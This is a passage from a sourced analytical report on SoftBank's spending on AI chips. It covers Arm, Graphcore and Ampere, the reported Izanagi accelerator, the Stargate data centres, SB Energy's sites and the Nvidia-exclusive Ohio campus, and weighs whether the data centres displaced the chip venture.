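SoftBank owns almost 90% of Arm, so most of the money it pays Arm stays within the group. The agreement also makes Arm's licensing business look stronger than it is, because it supplied 27% of licence and other revenue between July and September 2026. The accounts show that SoftBank is paying Arm for substantial engineering work, but not whether the result will be an accelerator, a CPU or something else.

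### Haas on both sides

Rene Haas now has a senior position at both the buyer and the seller. He runs Arm and has led SoftBank Group International since April 2026. On 23 November, Arm announced that he would also become vice chairman of SoftBank on 1 December and that a new agreement would keep him at Arm through 2033, according to TechPowerUp's *Arm CEO Rene Haas Affirms Long-Term Commitment to Lead Company's Next Phase*.

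The announcement followed rumours that Nvidia had approached Haas about becoming its chief executive (Udinmwen, 2026, *Arm CEO Rene Haas extends contract after rumors he was apparently approached*). If the rumours were true, SoftBank had an obvious reason to promote him, because it would otherwise have lost the head of its most valuable chip company to the competitor that Son reportedly wanted to challenge.

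His posts could make it easier for Arm, Ampere and Graphcore to share engineers. They could also create a conflict of interest, since the price SoftBank pays for Arm's services affects Arm's other shareholders. Arm says in its list of business risks that SoftBank's interests could conflict with theirs.

### Two claims of joint development

Peddie wrote that Graphcore and Ampere are jointly developing the Izanagi chip, which would combine an IPU with Ampere's CPU technology. The combination makes technical sense because every accelerator needs a CPU. But Peddie cites no company statement, and SoftBank mentioned neither Graphcore nor Izanagi when it announced or completed the Ampere purchase.

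Peddie's article also probably misstates the Bow IPU's on-chip memory as 47.5 megabytes. That would be about 32 kilobytes per processor, far too little for the way an IPU works. Tom's Hardware lists the older chip's memory bandwidth as 47.5 terabytes per second, so Peddie may have confused the two specifications. His claims about Izanagi could still be correct, but the likely error is a reason to seek a second source.

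Kumar's claim that Arm developed its new chip, the AGI CPU, with Graphcore is weaker still. Arm named Meta as its co-developer and did not mention Graphcore in the launch announcement, and Meta also describes the chip as a joint project with Arm. Arm's accounts list a development agreement under which Ampere's engineers work for Arm, but it took effect in March 2026, the month the chip launched, too late to have produced it. Between April and June, Arm spent $5 million on that agreement and earned $5.4 million from Ampere under separate licensing and service arrangements. Arm reported no material transactions with SoftBank companies other than the consulting agreement and its dealings with Ampere and Arm China. Graphcore could have helped informally, or it could be the unnamed subsidiary in the consulting agreement, but neither possibility is evidence that it worked on the chip.

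### The disclosed spending

| Item | Amount | Included in the total? |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of Graphcore, July 2024 | $500–600 million (Peddie's estimate) | Yes |
| Purchase of Ampere, November 2025 | $6.5 billion | Yes |
| New share in Graphcore, April 2026 | $457 million | Yes |
| **Total** | **About $7.5 billion** | |
| SoftBank's agreement with Arm, to September 2026 | About $1.25 billion in revenue for Arm | No, because most of it stays within the group |
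| Arm's purchase of DreamBig, a networking chip company, July 2026 | About $265 million | No, because Arm paid |

The total is about 7.5% of the $100 billion in Bloomberg's first report and a quarter of the $30 billion that SoftBank might have contributed. SoftBank owns Graphcore and Ampere outright, so no Gulf investor holds a share in either.

The largest omission from the total is Arm's research and development spending, which was $838 million between April and June 2026, up from $650 million a year earlier. Arm does not separate the cost of the AGI CPU from the cost of the designs it licenses, so any estimate of the chip's share would be a guess. The total also leaves out SoftBank's non-controlling minority stake in Intel.

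Even with a generous allowance for Arm, the $7.5 billion spent on acquisitions is far below $100 billion. Most of it went toward a CPU company, and only about $1 billion went to Graphcore, the one business in the group that has sold an accelerator meant to replace Nvidia's.

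## Stargate and the chips SoftBank's data centres use

On 21 January 2025, eleven months after Bloomberg's first Izanagi story, Son helped launch Stargate, a company that would build data centres for OpenAI in the United States, at the White House. It intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately, according to SoftBank Group's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025). That first $100 billion was for data centres and is separate from the $100 billion in the Izanagi reports.

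SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations, and Son became chairman. The first equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company. Arm and Nvidia were both listed as technology partners, but of the two only Nvidia had a specific job, which was to build and operate the computing system with Oracle and OpenAI.

Son presented MGX as an investment partner at the launch, according to Fortune (2025). MGX's involvement shows that a Gulf investor was willing to fund one of Son's AI projects, but the money was for data centres that a customer badly wanted. The announcement did not mention developing a chip, so MGX's stake is not evidence that a Gulf investor backed Izanagi.

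### What SoftBank is building

SoftBank takes part in the construction through SB Energy, its majority-owned developer of power plants and data centres. In January 2026 SoftBank and OpenAI invested $1 billion in SB Energy, and OpenAI leased a 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Milam County, Texas, according to Morrison Foerster, SoftBank's law firm. In August OpenAI leased about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity for 20 years at the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's announcement does not call the Ohio campus a Stargate site, although the campus serves the same purpose.

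SB Energy had no data centre in operation when it filed to go public at the end of August. Its filing listed 0.8 gigawatts under construction and 8.0 gigawatts under contract but not yet started, according to Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy*. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in Ohio in 2028, with construction there lasting until 2032.

| SB Energy site | Tenant | Capacity | State, autumn 2026 | AI chips |
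|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos, Austin, Texas | A SoftBank affiliate | 50 MW in the first phase | Under construction | Not disclosed |
| Milam County, Texas | OpenAI | 1.2 GW | Under construction | Probably the site of the Jalapeño talks |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | OpenAI | About 8 GW | In development | Nvidia only |
| Scurry County, Texas | None yet | 900 MW | In development | Not disclosed |

SB Energy planned to report more than $400 billion in data-centre contracts, according to a draft prospectus that the Wall Street Journal obtained and 李 summarised in *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*. OpenAI has contracted for nearly all of the capacity and pays for each part only once it becomes available. SB Energy warned in the draft that it depended heavily on OpenAI. To win OpenAI as a tenant, SB Energy had granted it warrants (rights to acquire shares) worth about $5.5 billion by the end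 of June.

### The argument for a guaranteed buyer

Graphcore's IPU failed largely because the biggest buyers stayed with Nvidia. Stargate might solve that problem for a later SoftBank chip. OpenAI runs a few models on enormous numbers of accelerators, so it could adapt its software to a new chip once and spread the cost over a huge order. SoftBank helps finance OpenAI, is building data centres for it and owns companies that could design the chip.

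Richard Kaye of Comgest, a fund manager that has long invested in SoftBank, made a similar argument in August 2025. He told Bloomberg that Son "sees himself as the natural provider of AI semiconductor technology" and wants to control both ends of the supply chain (Lee, 2025, *SoftBank stakes in Nvidia, TSMC show Son’s focus on AI gear*). SoftBank had also mentioned Stargate when it explained why it was buying Ampere.

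The argument holds only if SoftBank can choose the chips. In most large leases, the landlord provides the land, power and building, and the tenant chooses the computers. SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, about 13%, is too small for it to dictate that choice. The $5.5 billion in warrants given to OpenAI to attract it as a tenant also suggest that it had the stronger position in the negotiations, so its landlord probably could not have insisted on an unproven accelerator.

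### Nvidia's position in Ohio

OpenAI says the Ohio campus "will exclusively host NVIDIA AI compute infrastructure", and its announcement gives no end date for the exclusivity. The campus accounts for about 91% of the capacity in SB Energy's portfolio.

If OpenAI abandons its lease and no other tenant appears, Nvidia will reportedly cover SB Energy's loss on a sale of the site, up to $105 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). That limit is about three times the $33.5 billion in cash that SoftBank and its subsidiaries held in March 2026 (SoftBank Group, 2026, *Financial Report 2026*). SB Energy acknowledged in its draft prospectus that its ability to finance the campus depended largely on Nvidia's guarantee. Graphcore, Ampere and Arm could not offer lenders a similar guarantee.

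Nvidia has a strong reason to take the risk. Each generation of its systems in Ohio could contain about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, according to DataCenterNews. SoftBank's largest data-centre project therefore relies on Nvidia, the company Izanagi was supposed to challenge.

Arm may still earn money there, because Nvidia's current systems pair its GPUs with its own Arm-based CPUs, on which Arm would normally collect royalties. The exclusivity might also allow ordinary servers with Arm or Ampere CPUs, depending on how the contracts define AI infrastructure. Neither possibility would make SoftBank a competitor to Nvidia in accelerators.

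### OpenAI's own accelerator

On 24 June 2026, OpenAI and Broadcom, which helps other companies design custom chips, unveiled OpenAI's first chip, an inference accelerator called Jalapeño. The two companies developed it in nine months, according to *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026). By June 2026, Izanagi had been in the news for more than two years without a public prototype.

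In early December, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its 'Jalapeño' AI Chips* reported that OpenAI was discussing installing about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre it would lease from SB Energy. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips*, wrote that the talks concern a 1.2-gigawatt site near Austin with two planned buildings of about 300 and 450 megawatts, but noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The site is probably Milam County. Its two buildings and the 50 megawatts at Cosmos would add up to the 0.8 gigawatts that SB Energy had under construction.

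SB Energy was seeking to borrow billions of dollars for the building, at an interest rate that one person put in the high teens and another said was not final, according to 新浪财经's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026). At 17%, every $1 billion borrowed would cost $170 million a year in interest. Lenders may be as worried about OpenAI's finances or the construction as about the chip, which will not ship in volume until late 2027. But they would probably be just as wary of a new SoftBank accelerator, without Nvidia's guarantee to reassure them.

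If the talks succeed, SB Energy will have shown that it can host an accelerator that competes with Nvidia's. OpenAI will also be a harder customer for SoftBank to win, because a SoftBank inference chip would have to beat both Nvidia's products and the chip OpenAI commissioned for its own use.

No orders of Graphcore, Ampere or Arm chips for SB Energy's sites have been publicly confirmed. Companies often keep such orders private, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that none exist. OpenAI is a named customer for Arm's AGI CPU and could install it in Texas, but Arm has not linked the chip to any of these sites.

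### Where SoftBank can choose for itself

A SoftBank accelerator is most likely to appear first at Cosmos. A SoftBank affiliate has leased the site for 15 years at a total rent of about $2.5 billion, so the group will be its own customer there. Haaland (2026) reports in *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* that Graphcore has also put its US engineering headquarters on the site, a former 3M campus. When Haaland's local newspaper repeatedly asked SB Energy whether it was building a data centre, the company's spokesperson kept describing a research centre, although SB Energy called the project a data centre dozens of times in its stock-market filing.

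Both descriptions could be right. Cosmos, a 50-megawatt data centre beside Graphcore's engineers, would be a sensible place to test a new accelerator on real work. That is an inference from the location and the tenant, since neither SB Energy nor SoftBank has disclosed what the building will hold. Even if Graphcore filled all of Cosmos, the site would be less than 1% of SB Energy's portfolio.

SoftBank's telecoms subsidiary, SoftBank Corp., buys its own computers in Japan and has chosen Nvidia chips for them. In December 2025 it started up a system with 1,224 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, designed to grow to more than 4,000 (SoftBank Corp., 2025). It uses the system to develop Sarashina, a Japanese language model, and rents out computing power to customers.

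SB Neo, a planned American "neocloud" (a company that specialises in renting out AI accelerators), could become a much bigger buyer of chips. SoftBank Group says it will own 49% of the company and SoftBank Corp. will own 51%. The service should open in the year to March 2028. SB Neo will own or control its computers, so SoftBank will have far more say over the chips than it has as OpenAI's landlord. The announcement did not name a chip supplier.

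The consulting firm McKinsey has warned that neoclouds are fragile businesses because little except hardware distinguishes them, as Wheatley (2026) noted in *SoftBank unveils plans to enter the US neocloud business with SB Neo*. An exclusive SoftBank chip would distinguish SB Neo but make the service harder to sell, because customers who rent accelerators by the hour usually want the ones their software already runs on.

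SB Neo's size is also uncertain. In July SoftBank said that SB Neo would draw on the 10 gigawatts of infrastructure SoftBank was developing and would eventually reach 10 gigawatts itself. In August OpenAI leased about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at the 10-gigawatt Ohio campus, and much of the remaining power there will presumably go to cooling and other equipment. Unless SoftBank had other sites in mind, SB Neo will need much more land and electricity. The 900 megawatts in Scurry County had no tenant in August, but SoftBank has not assigned them to SB Neo.

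### Where the money went

SoftBank had invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI by the end of 2025, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026). It added $20 billion between April and June 2026 and planned another $10 billion, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026). Son told shareholders in June that he expected the total to reach $64.6 billion by October. That total would be almost nine times the roughly $7.5 billion SoftBank has visibly spent on Graphcore and Ampere, and more than 60 times what it has put into Graphcore alone.

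SoftBank had rebuilt a holding of about $3 billion in Nvidia by March 2025, then sold all of it that October for $5.83 billion and planned to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025).

SoftBank kept its shares in Intel, and the rise in their price helped lift its investment gains to ¥1.86 trillion (about $12 billion) between April and June 2026, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Logs 17.7 Pct Net Profit Fall for April-June* (2026).

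In the next quarter, SoftBank lost ¥1.12 trillion ($7.1 billion), its first quarterly loss in nearly two years. Analysts had expected a profit of ¥129 billion. Falls in the shares of Arm and Intel contributed to the loss, according to IANS's *SoftBank reports $7.1 billion quarterly loss as AI investment concerns weigh* (2026).

SoftBank lost another $3.7 billion on advance payments for American data-centre equipment that it no longer wanted, some of it for Ohio. That is about half of its total visible spending on chip companies. Yoshimitsu Goto, the chief financial officer, said competition for power equipment had forced SoftBank to buy before it had settled the specifications. SoftBank may recover up to $2.1 billion through rebates on future purchases, according to a Reuters report in 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026).

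Debt is the more lasting burden. SoftBank's financing costs more than doubled in the quarter to ¥462 billion (about $2.9 billion), nearly three times its total investment in Graphcore. It took out $11.87 billion in term loans and sold $10 billion of dollar bonds and ¥1 trillion of yen bonds. It also increased a loan secured on its Arm shares by $5 billion, to about $25 billion.

SB Energy aims to raise about $5 billion in outside money through a stock-market listing. But the company has considered waiting until December or 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. A delay could also hold up a $3 billion investment that Nvidia tied to the listing.

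### Did Stargate replace the chip venture or prepare for it?

The spending suggests that OpenAI and its data centres displaced the venture Bloomberg described in 2024. They used up much of SoftBank's capacity to borrow. Son could once have pledged Arm shares to raise SoftBank's $30 billion for Izanagi, but those shares now secure a $25 billion loan, and he has many other commitments to fund. OpenAI and its data centres did not take the $70 billion that might have come from the Middle East, because no investor is known to have promised it.

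SoftBank kept investing in chips after Stargate began. It bought Ampere, put new money into Graphcore and continued to pay Arm for design work. By February 2026 it was reporting Arm, Graphcore and Ampere together as a new "AI Computing" segment. In June, Son told shareholders he wanted SoftBank to be the clear world leader in chips and in its three other priority fields, according to the Thai news site RYT9. He may see the data centres as a future market for chips his companies have yet to finish.

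The Ohio contracts are hard to reconcile with that reading. If Son had mainly wanted a market for his own accelerators, he would have tried to keep his largest campus open to them. He may have had no choice, since SB Energy needed Nvidia's guarantee to finance the site, but the contracts still do not leave it open to his chips. Displacement better explains what happened to the $100 billion rival to Nvidia. SoftBank could still build a smaller chip business to supply Cosmos, SB Neo and perhaps Scurry County. Its choice of accelerators for the first two will be the clearest sign of whether it is doing so.
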